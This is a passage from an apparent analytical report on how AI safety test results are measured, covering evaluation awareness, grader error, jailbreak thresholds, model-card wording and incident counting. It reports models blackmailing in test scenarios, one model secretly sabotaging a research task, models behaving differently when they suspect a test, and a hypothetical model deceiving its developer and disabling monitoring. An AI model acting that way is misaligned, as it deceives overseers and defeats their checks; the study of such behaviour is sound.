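Dropping every run in which the model mentioned or suspected a test would measure how it behaves when it takes the situation to be real. That is closer to what a customer wants to know, but the result is reliable only if the model's statements reflect what influences its behaviour and the two groups of runs are otherwise alike. Dropping the runs that the model took to be real would measure how it behaves when it thinks someone is watching. Over all 500 runs, the blackmail rate was between 16.0% and 29.8%, depending on how the 69 runs without a published result turned out. This overall rate also depends on how convincing the scenario was.

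If s is the share of runs that the model treats as real, and it always takes a view, the overall rate is:

55.1% × s + 6.5% × (1 − s)

If the model treats 25% of runs as real (s = 25%), the overall rate is about 19%. A later model that behaved the same way within each group but treated only 5% of runs as real would have a rate of about 9%. It would look about twice as safe only because it recognised the test more often.

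Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning may not show what it believes. Asking a model whether it is being tested can also change its answer. When *I must delete the evidence* (2026) added a similar instruction to a test involving criminal orders, models treated the instruction itself as a sign of a test.

More recent results show a much smaller gap. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave models a simulated research job that included an experiment they might object to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in seven of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test (58%) and four of the eight in which it didn't (50%). Dropping the 12 would barely change the rate, but it would widen the 95% confidence interval from about 34–74% to 22–78%. Lynch and colleagues kept all 20 runs in the published rate and chose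 their main examples from runs in which the model didn't mention a test. This is a sensible compromise, because runs that mention a test make less convincing examples but still belong in the rate's denominator.

Other experiments differ on the size and even the direction of the effect. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* reports only small changes in behaviour when researchers added or removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of eight openly available models. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* warns that a model may comply more readily with harmful requests if it thinks there will be no real consequences. The kind of test a model suspects also matters. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing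 its limits. Deleting every run with a remark about testing could therefore raise or lower the measured rate.

The remaining runs would still include some in which the model recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes simple classifiers that used models' internal activity to tell test prompts from real ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the best classifier for each model would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time. The two kinds of prompt came from different collections, so the classifiers may partly have detected differences in style.

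Deletion would also tend to remove the most serious scenarios. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that models can reasonably suspect a test when given a high-stakes task they are unlikely to get in practice. A better option is to keep the runs and publish the recognition rate beside the safety results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this, comparing how often the model mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in ordinary traffic. The rates were similar except on the jailbreak test, so readers have reason to be more cautious about that result.

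### Deaths removed from a heart trial

Drug regulators learned to distrust late exclusions partly from a trial of Anturane in the late 1970s. More than 1,500 people who had recently had a heart attack received either the drug or a placebo. Temple (2018), in *Data Quality*, a talk by an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes how removing a few deaths changed the result:

| Cardiac deaths counted | Placebo | Anturane | p-value |
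|---|---|---|---|
| As the trial team presented them | 62 | 43 | 0.058 |
| With patients ruled out after death restored | 63 | 51 | above 0.2 |
| With all other excluded deaths restored too | 82 | 65 | 0.162 |

The team had removed nine patients after they died, eight of them from the Anturane group. Six had supposedly been ineligible from the start, for reasons such as another illness or joining too late, and three had not taken their pills. Removing those nine deaths, out of more than 1,500 patients, turned a weak result into a nearly significant one.

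The trial also left out deaths within seven days of starting treatment or more than seven days after stopping it. This rule removed more deaths, but in similar proportions from both groups, so it had little effect on the comparison. Temple considers it controversial but not critical. He objects much more strongly to ruling a patient ineligible after the patient has died, especially if the people deciding might know which treatment the patient received.

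The team's classification of deaths was also unreliable. The team counted 24 sudden deaths on placebo and six on Anturane in the first six months. After Temple reviewed about half of all the deaths in the trial, the count was 18 to 11. He acknowledges that he worked alone, knew which treatment each patient had received and concentrated on early sudden deaths, so his audit was one-sided. The FDA concluded that the classification couldn't be trusted and declined to approve the drug, rather than treating 18 to 11 as the corrected result. OpenAI made a similar choice when it dropped SWE-bench Verified instead of publishing a higher score based on its partial audit.

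AI testers can avoid the Anturane team's mistake by hiding the results from the reviewers who decide whether each task is valid. The reviewers would get a mixture of passed and failed tasks, without the model's name or score. The testers would then apply the reviewers' decisions to every model.

### When auditors may set an error aside

Financial auditors also find errors that look like one-off accidents. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009) and IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022) define an anomaly as an error that is demonstrably not representative of errors in the population. Auditors may call an error an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances" and with a high degree of certainty, after doing extra work to show that the error doesn't affect the remaining items. If several errors share a feature, such as a location or a period, auditors may find and test every item with that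 feature.

An audit of SWE-bench Verified found faults in 82 tasks, more than half of those it examined. This is a reason to suspect the 362 unaudited tasks too, including the ones that models passed. Likewise, a tester who finds that a changed website has broken one OSWorld task should check every task that uses the site.

The anomaly rule would be too strict to apply to every broken task, because faults are common in AI tests and some are easy to prove. A task that rejects a known correct solution is more like a cancelled cheque, which auditors can replace. The anomaly rule suits cases that depend on judgement, such as a scenario that seems unrealistic only after the model has misbehaved in it.

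An auditor still counts a proven anomaly in the estimate of total error. Suppose an auditor tests £1 million of a £20 million account and finds £10,000 of errors, including £6,000 from an anomaly. The auditor multiplies the other £4,000 by 20 to get £80,000, then adds the £6,000, for an estimate of £86,000. The equivalent in an AI test would be to leave an anomalous failure out of the projected rate but still report it.

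## Deciding what counts as a failure

Even when every task in a test is valid, someone has to decide which of the model's outputs are failures. Usually, the tester writes a rule describing forbidden behaviour, a grader applies it to each output, and the tester sets a severity threshold for including violations in the published figure. People may then review some of the grader's decisions and overturn them.

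Some outputs are hard to classify. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a model refused to help with what it called emotional abuse, then listed the manipulation tactics anyway as things "to recognise". The study counts such replies as successful jailbreaks and warns against judging them from a preview, because the opening refusal is misleading.

Some graders only look for certain words. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), the main grader counts a response as a jailbreak if it has at least 10 characters, contains none of 30 refusal phrases and isn't a block or error message from the provider. This rule is free to apply to about 215,000 responses, but it can miss a reply that refuses and then helps, and it can count a polite change of subject as a jailbreak. The researchers therefore also report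 results from an AI grader. For xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), a separate model decided whether Grok "assisted or refused", which leaves no category for a reply that did both.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), graders give each response two separate scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much it helps someone carry out that behaviour. A response that condemns a crime but gives usable instructions can score 0 on the first scale and 2 on the second. A different document sets the scores that count as a violation for each kind of harm, so MLCommons can change the threshold without grading the responses again.

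Moving a threshold can change a rate greatly, as the severity cutoff did in OpenAI's Codex simulation.

### How grader errors change a rate

A grader can miss real failures and can also flag acceptable outputs. On average, the observed failure rate will be:

TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Here a is the true failure rate, the share of outputs that break the written rule. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those failures that the grader catches. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable outputs that the grader counts as failures.

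Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally unsafe systems can appear different. Both systems fail 50% of the time, and the grader correctly judges 80% of each system's outputs. Yet the observed failure rates are 60% for one system and 46% for the other. The grader therefore catches 90% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its acceptable outputs, compared with 76% and 16% for the second. If a publisher reported only the grader's 80% accuracy, readers could not tell that the grader's errors caused the gap.

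A grader's error rate can vary by model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two graders often marked one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error that was rare with other models. They recommend reporting the grader's error rates separately for each model and each jailbreak method.

If a grader's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are the same for two models, the observed gap between the models' unsafe rates is the true gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR). Grader errors then make the gap look smaller but don't change which model looks safer, as long as TPR is higher than FPR. The same applies to one model tested under two conditions. Maple and colleagues found that jailbreaks raised the average unsafe rate of eight models from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. If TPR − FPR were 0.8 in both conditions, the true gap would be about 9.5 points.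 But jailbreaks often change the style of an answer, which may change the grader's error rates.

### Rare failures and human review

False alarms can overwhelm a low failure rate. Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of 100,000 outputs, and the grader catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable outputs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
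| Acceptable outputs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All outputs | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The observed rate is about 1.09%, nearly 11 times the true rate. If the next model failed half as often, its observed rate would still be 1.04%, so readers would hardly notice the improvement.

A tester who knows both error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

a = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

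This correction is fragile when failures are rare. If the tester thought the false positive rate was 0.9% when it was really 1%, the corrected estimate would be 0.21%, about twice the true rate.

Human review works better for false alarms. Reviewers who read all 1,089 flagged outputs and made no mistakes would discard the 999 false alarms, leaving a rate of 0.09%. But they would not see the 10 failures the grader missed. In general, a perfect review of flagged outputs gives a rate of TPR × a. If a grader caught only 10% of the failures, the rate after review would be 0.01%, and nothing in the flagged outputs would reveal the other 90 failures.

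To look for missed failures, reviewers have to read some unflagged outputs. A random sample of 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of the 10 missed failures in this example. If reviewers read 3,000 and found none, the 95% upper confidence limit would still be about 99 missed failures. A tester can search more efficiently by running a second grader that flags outputs more readily, then having people read the additional outputs it flags.

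### What happens when the grader changes

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight AI graders judge the same 900 answers from a small Qwen model, using the same four categories. An answer was evasive if it avoided the request without giving harmful detail. Four of the graders gave these results:

| Grader | Refused | Evasive | Complied | Gibberish | Success rate if only compliance counts | Success rate if everything except refusal counts |
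|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 554 | 330 | 9 | 7 | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 432 | 311 | 152 | 5 | 16.9% | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 372 | 325 | 198 | 5 | 22.0% | 58.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 349 | 305 | 223 | 23 | 24.8% | 61.2% |

Depending on the choice of grader, a tester could report that the jailbreaks succeeded 1% or 61% of the time on the same answers. The lowest compliance rates came from three small graders, which classed many compliant answers as evasive. Many of the attacks asked for harmful information in the form of fiction or history, and the small graders may have reacted to the form instead of the content. When Bin Safi left those three out, the highest compliance rate was still 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest, depending on the set of answers.

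Overall agreement between graders can hide the fact that one of them never uses a category. Llama classified none of another model's 900 answers as compliance, yet it agreed with the reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of them, because most were refusals, which both graders usually recognised. Reporting the number of answers each grader put in each category is easy and would have shown that Llama's compliance category was empty.

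The reference grader, Gemini, also appears to have been too lenient. Four volunteers labelled samples of the answers, and their labels gave compliance rates of 27.1% and 28.2% for the two models, compared with 16.5% and 14.9% from Gemini on the same answers. The samples were small, and the volunteers agreed with Gemini on fewer than half of the answers it had classed as evasive.

A grader built for the job isn't necessarily accurate either. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared graders with human labels on 596 outputs. A specialised classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful outputs, but 16.5% of its flags were false alarms. Three general chat models made few false alarms but caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful outputs. If 40% of a set of outputs were harmful, graders with these error rates would report that between about 3% and 47% were.

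Graders also err in different directions. Bin Safi's small graders missed harmful answers, whereas Maple and colleagues found that AI graders tended to class safe answers as unsafe. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) adds that the results depend on the grading procedure as well as the model that carries it out. A developer therefore can't assume that its grader is cautious without checking it on the kinds of answers in its own test.

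In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), the reported success rate of one attack ranged from 6% to 88% depending on which AI model graded it. The grading model also guided the attack, and each result came from a separate run, so the range reflects differences in the attacks as well as in the grading. A weak grader can spoil such an attack by giving it poor feedback and can also misjudge the outcome.

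### Partial compliance and split decisions

Researchers disagree about how much a model must help before a jailbreak counts as successful. Maple and colleagues describe three definitions in published work: the model doesn't explicitly refuse, it makes a real attempt to answer, or it achieves the harmful aim of the request. They suggest that these differences partly explain why they couldn't reproduce some published success rates.

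Details in the grader's instructions can also decide borderline cases. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) includes a grading prompt under which an answer without specific, useful information counts as a refusal, which lowers the success rate. Under the same prompt, graders choose the higher score when they are unsure how specific and convincing an answer is. Both instructions are reasonable, but readers need to see them to interpret the result.

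Using several graders creates another threshold, because the tester has to choose how many must agree. The red-team study of Anthropic's models used five and published the results for every possible choice, including these:

| Graders who must call an attempt successful | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 (headline) | 5.76% | 8.19% |
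| All 5 | 1.37% | 4.11% |

Opus 4.8 looks slightly less safe than Fable 5.1 if one grader is enough to count something as a failure, and much safer if all five must agree. The headline threshold of four graders is defensible because it limits false alarms, but the full table shows that the ranking depends on the threshold.

Revising the rule after grading can have just as large an effect. After Claude Opus 5 had first labelled the Qwen answers, Bin Safi made several decisions about unclear cases. One was to class answers as evasive instead of as refusals if they explained how to prevent a crime when the request had been for help committing it. Together, the decisions raised the share of answers that weren't refusals from 42.3% to 58.7%. The compliance rate rose only from 21.8% to 22.0%, so the revision would matter much more to a publisher using the broad definition than to one using the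 strict definition.

### "Not egregious"

Google DeepMind has people review outputs that its automated safety tests flag. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports that the losses were "overwhelmingly either a) false positives or b) not egregious". "Losses" appears to mean cases in which the new model did worse. The same wording appears in the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and the card for Gemini 3.8 Flash, although the results were very different. These are the changes from the earlier model in percentage points, where a plus sign means more violations or more unjustified refusals:

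| Model | Text violations | Image violations | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +8.7 | +12.9 | Not listed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −10.4 | +3.1 | +3.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −3.9 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | −1.35 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.17 | 0 | +0.84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.4 | 0 | +1.1 |

For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sentence also has to cover the 5.4-point rise in violations on the multilingual test. None of these cards gives the number of outputs people reviewed or the number in each group. The cards don't identify the reviewers or state whether they knew which model produced each output. The only review the cards mention is of flagged content, so a reader can't tell whether anyone sampled the unflagged outputs.

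Combining the two groups is a particular problem because a false positive is the grader's mistake, while a violation that is "not egregious" is still the model's. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 flagged outputs and find 10 serious violations. The other 990 could be 940 false positives and 50 mild violations, or 40 false positives and 950 mild violations. The sentence would fit both results, but the model would have committed 60 violations in the first case and 960 in the second. "Overwhelmingly" also leaves room for some egregious violations, and the cards don't report how many there were.

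Google DeepMind said in the 2.5 Flash card that the violations mostly involved explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, often for creative work such as historical fiction. That detail helps readers judge whether the violations were mild, but the later cards omit it. Google DeepMind also calls the increases in unjustified refusals "non-egregious" in the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.5 Flash cards, without explaining what an egregious refusal would be.

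There is still a good case for this kind of review. When failures are rare, most flags can be false, and a company that treated every flag as a real violation could delay a safe model or train it to refuse too much. Flagged outputs are also the most likely place to find serious violations, so a team with limited time should start there. Google DeepMind leaves the automated results in the table instead of replacing them with lower ones after review.

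The company also has other ways to find failures that its grader misses. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, specialists outside the model's development team looked for problems by hand and found "no egregious concerns". For Gemini 2.5 Flash, separate evaluators used prompts that the model team hadn't seen and found safety performance similar to Gemini 2.0 Flash's. These checks make it less likely that the grader missed many failures, but the cards don't include counts from these checks either.

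### Borderline requests and over-refusal

Developers usually measure failures on harmful requests and over-refusal on harmless ones. A borderline request, such as a question about how a poison works, could come from a student, a novelist or someone planning a murder. Developers have to put such requests in one set or the other, and the choice changes both rates.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 requests classed as harmful and 1,000 classed as harmless. The model answers 50 of the harmful ones and refuses 20 of the harmless ones. The harmful set includes 100 borderline requests, of which the model answers 40 and refuses 60. The tester could treat the borderline requests in four ways:

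| Treatment of the 100 borderline requests | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them all as harmful | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) |
| Move them all to harmless | 10 of 900 (1.1%) | 80 of 1,100 (7.3%) |
| Leave them all out | 10 of 900 (1.1%) | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) |
| Move only the 40 that the model answered | 10 of 960 (1.0%) | 20 of 1,040 (1.9%) |

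Moving the whole group makes one rate look better and the other worse. Leaving it out improves the first rate without worsening the second. If the tester reclassifies requests after seeing the answers, both rates can improve even though the model hasn't changed. This can happen unintentionally, because a request can seem more innocent after someone has read a harmless answer to it.

The tester can prevent this by classifying requests before running the model and keeping borderline requests as a third group with their own refusal rate. Reviewers may still reject some labels, as they did for many of the prompts labeled harmless in the multilingual study by Neuwinger and colleagues.

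Publishing both rates also makes it harder to improve one at the expense of the other. Google DeepMind reported that models after Gemini 2.0 were more willing to answer prompts that earlier ones might have wrongly refused, and its tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash also found more violations. With Gemini 3 Pro, text violations fell and unjustified refusals rose. But both rates can fall together. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports that text violations fell by 3.1 points and unjustified refusals by 10.4 points compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

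Unjustified refusals then rose in four cards in a row, Flash 3.5 through Flash 3.8. Each card describes them as low, but readers can't check this because the cards give only the changes.

### Hiding the model from the reviewer

In a clinical trial, someone who knows which patients received the new drug may judge those patients' symptoms more generously. Trials therefore often use blinded assessors, who don't know which treatment each patient received. In 2012, Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed 21 trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcomes. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36%.

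As with checks for broken tasks, AI testers should hide the model's name from the reviewers. They should also mix unflagged outputs with the flagged ones and hide the automated grader's verdict, because a reviewer who expects most flags to be false may dismiss a real failure. Experienced reviewers may still recognise a model's style. AI graders have a similar weakness, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite research showing that these graders can favour their own outputs.

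Blinding doesn't help if the available categories are misleading. Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents with depression, was sponsored by the drug's manufacturer and published in 2001. The trial team had coded suicidal thoughts and behaviour as "emotional lability", a term that usually means rapid changes of mood. The paper concluded that paroxetine was generally well tolerated and effective.

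In 2015, Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the trial's original data in the *BMJ*. They counted suicidal or self-injurious behaviour in 11 of the 93 patients on paroxetine, compared with five in the original paper. They concluded that the drug was no more effective than a placebo and increased harms, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

The reanalysis was possible because the trial's records included more detailed descriptions of what happened to patients. An AI developer that keeps only the label "not egregious" would make a similar check impossible. It should keep each output, the original grade and the reviewer's reason for changing that grade, so that others can apply different categories. Le Noury and colleagues examined the detailed case report forms of only about a third of the patients, and found harms missing from the trial's summary data. Even a careful recount can therefore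 miss events if it starts from an incomplete list.

### Keeping a record of small failures

Auditors also find many errors that are too small to matter individually. The international standard ISA 450 requires them to record every misstatement they find unless it is clearly trivial, which means far smaller than an error that could mislead readers of the accounts. If they are unsure whether an error is clearly trivial, they must record it. They then consider the recorded errors that the company hasn't corrected, both individually and together. If an error of £100,000 would matter, ten uncorrected overstatements of £15,000 each would matter too.

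Under this rule, a developer that records only egregious violations sets the threshold far too high. It could reasonably leave out a stray swear word in a crime story, but it would have to record a hateful paragraph even if reviewers considered it mild. A single total would combine violations of different kinds, so the developer should report a count for each severity level. OpenAI did something similar for its Codex simulation, reporting 34 severe flags and the rate of milder ones.

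A developer that reviews flagged outputs already has most of the necessary numbers. It could report, for example, "Two reviewers who did not know which model was new read all 1,089 flagged outputs and found 999 false positives, 84 mild violations and six serious ones. They also read 3,000 unflagged outputs and found no violations."

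## Counting incidents in deployed systems

Once a model is in public use, nobody can grade everything it does, so publishers count the harms that come to light. To interpret such a count, readers need a definition of an incident and some idea of why people report cases, such as a legal duty. They also need a measure of exposure, which is the amount of use during which an incident could have happened. The count is roughly:

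exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents reported

The AI Incident Database's total rose 55% from 2024 to 2025. Assuming the share of incidents reported stayed the same, the incident rate fell by 22% if AI use doubled, but rose by 29% if use grew by a fifth. Nobody has a good measure of worldwide AI use or of the share of incidents reported, so the count can't show whether AI became safer.

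A new reporting duty can multiply the number of reported incidents even if incidents are no more frequent. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, says in *The Work Never Stops* (2026) that online platforms sent it 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, after a new law had expanded their duty to report. NCMEC attributes the rise to the law and considers the new figure more realistic.

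Dividing the number of incidents by a measure of exposure, such as miles traveled, separates changes in danger from changes in use. According to the AI Incident Database, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The number of deaths fell by much less, because people now fly many more miles.

### Two public databases

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They normally exclude failed tests, service outages and attack demonstrations that hurt nobody. A hazard that has not yet led to an event is classed as an "issue". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced this category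 after a backlog of such reports had built up.

The OECD's monitor uses language models instead of editors. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the models sort news events into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. The hazard category is very broad. In early December 2026, the monitor listed as hazards a speech by the head of MI6 and a warning about human extinction from an investor in Anthropic. Editors at the AI Incident Database would normally exclude both.

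The two databases also differ on near misses. In Taiwan, bank staff and police stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money to a scammer who had used AI-generated photos. The OECD's monitor lists this as an incident, although the OECD's definition requires actual harm. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, it would be a near harm because someone outside the system intervened. Under the same rules, an event usually isn't a near harm if a robot's own safety mechanism shuts the robot down in time.

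Duplicates are a bigger problem for the automated monitor. The OECD's software compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already listed, and a language model decides whether they match. The list still had two entries for the same fall in the price of bitcoin, both dated 4 December. The software collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. For example, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website in June, but the OECD listed the breach in November, under the date of news about a new regulator. Editors at the AI Incident Database would add such an article to the record of the breach.

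Human editors can also count overlapping events, but they do so deliberately. They may create one record for a disinformation campaign and another for a single attack within it, if both are useful to researchers. They may record a distinct event as a "variant" of an existing incident if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms.

These choices lead to very different totals. Stanford HAI uses the AI Incident Database for its main yearly figure, 362 incidents in 2025, because it considers those records reliable and stable. It also reports that the OECD's monthly incident count averaged 326 over the six months to January 2026. At that rate, the OECD would count about 3,900 incidents in a year, nearly 11 times the database's 2025 figure. Including hazards raises the total further. The OECD's list of incidents and hazards grew by about 29 entries a day, from about 18,935 around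 10 November 2026 to 19,660 on 5 December.

Neither total is final. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 109 incidents from February to April, many of which had happened earlier. Its editor had been searching news from the Balkans and south-eastern Europe for events the database had missed. A rise in that region's count could therefore be due to these searches. The OECD has also been reclassifying events from before November 2024, when it changed its method.

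The OECD has tried dividing its incident count by the number of AI news events. According to its website, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news events, even though they seem to get more attention. The OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* found that the number of incidents was rising while the rate per AI news event was stable. This helps check whether the count is rising only because journalists write more about AI. But news coverage is a poor measure of exposure, since a burst of articles about company profits would lower the rate without making anyone safer.

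One incident can also contain many harms. Booth (2026), in *TIME*, cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. At that rate it would make about 160,000 in a day, yet a database could count the episode as one incident, just as it would a single faulty court filing. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible measure of exposure and clearly explain the gaps in coverage.

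### Serious incidents in European and Californian law

Legal definitions are narrower because they determine what companies must report. Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
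- serious harm to property or the environment

Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks have to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, which is a risk that a single incident involving certain dangerous uses or behaviours will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control over a model counts if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

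If a chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide and its answers contributed to the user's death, this would be a serious incident under the EU definition. It would not normally be a critical safety incident in California, because one death is far below the catastrophic threshold and the developer would not have lost control of the model. If a model secretly disabled its developer's monitoring during ordinary work and nobody was hurt, California's definition could apply, but the EU's probably would not.

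| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | EU serious incident | California critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot contributes to one user's suicide | Incident | Incident | Yes | Normally no |
| Model deceives its developer and disables monitoring, with no harm | Probably an issue | Probably a hazard | Probably no | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
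| Bank staff stop an AI romance scam | Incident (near harm) | Incident | No | No |
| Investor warns that AI could cause extinction | Excluded | Hazard | No | No |

The OpenAI agent's breach of the Australian website is harder to classify. The OECD calls it an incident. California would count it only if someone was injured or the agent deceived OpenAI in the way state law describes. A similar breach that exposed patients' records at a European hospital could be a serious incident, because EU law protects personal data as a fundamental right.

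SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymised yearly summary of the reports it receives, starting in 2027. A total of zero reports would be good news about catastrophes, but readers would learn little from it about less extreme harms.

### Users in distress

A company that runs a chatbot knows how much people use it, but it still has to choose a unit. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates by user and by message for three kinds of conversation:

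| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the user rates into numbers of people. With about 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people and 0.07% is 560,000. A count of 1.2 million people a week sounds far more alarming than a rate of one message in 2,000, though both are accurate.

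OpenAI's user and message rates for signs of suicide risk aren't directly comparable. The user rate covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message rate also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Under the narrower definition, the message rate would have been 0.05% or lower.

If u is the share of users affected, m is the average number of flagged messages from each affected user and M is the average number of messages from all users, the message rate is:

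u × m / M

For psychosis and mania, the message rate is one-seventh of the user rate. If users sent an average of 25 messages a week, each affected user would have sent between three and four flagged messages on average. If everyone then doubled their total messages by asking more about recipes and homework, the message rate would halve, even though the same number of people would be in distress.

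The rate also depends on the time period. If 0.15% of users show suicidal intent each week and the user base stays the same, the yearly figure could range from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to 7.8%, if they are different people each week. Fallback rates per session and simulated failure rates per conversation turn similarly depend on the unit chosen.

The number of people is more useful for planning crisis support, and the number of messages helps a company estimate the work of reviewing them. Neither is a count of harms caused by ChatGPT, because many people have suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot. About 5% of US adults report having seriously considered suicide in the past year.

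A safety figure would have to measure how often ChatGPT responded badly to these users. OpenAI estimates that an update cut undesired responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. The updated model responded as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations. OpenAI chose those conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the 9% failure rate can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people get bad responses each week.

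Because the events are rare, false alarms could inflate all these rates. OpenAI warns that its detection system has to allow some false alarms in order to catch enough of the real cases.

### AI-related reports of child abuse material

US technology companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC received 4,700 reports with a link to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The 22-fold rise from 2024 to 2025 does not by itself show that criminals were producing far more AI-generated abuse images.

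Most of the rise came from one company checking its own data. NCMEC states that Amazon AI Services sent more than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after detecting suspected abuse material in AI training datasets. NCMEC's breakdown of the year's reports is:

| Subject of the report | Approximate number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training data | 1,100,000 |
| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without prompts | 145,000 |
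| A link to AI, but too little information to say what it was | 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse material from uploaded images and text prompts | 30,000 |
| Other training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other AI-assisted exploitation, such as grooming | 3,000 |

Only about 0.5% of the reports were categorised as users generating or possessing AI-generated material. A researcher at Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, wondered why Amazon filed 380,000 of the nearly 500,000 reports in the first half of 2025. Amazon later said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Its scans had matched files to a database of known images of real victims.

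The remaining categories add up to about 330,000 reports, still a worrying rise to nearly five times the 2024 total of 67,000. Growth outside Amazon could be even larger, because the company opened its reporting channel in 2024 and may have made some of that year's reports. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), Amazon and its subsidiaries made 64,195 reports of all kinds in 2024.

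Amazon's reports still matter because each match may involve an image of a real child, but NCMEC says they contained no information it could act on. The Star quotes Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting service, as saying Amazon had provided "very little to almost no information" about where the material came from or whether it was still online. The law does not require Amazon to provide those details. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information for actionable reports.

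Ranking companies by their raw number of reports would make Amazon look worst and a company that never scanned its data look best. A better measure for training data would be matches per million files scanned, published with the number of files the company didn't scan. Reports about users need a separate rate, such as reports per million accounts.

### Waymo's injury crashes

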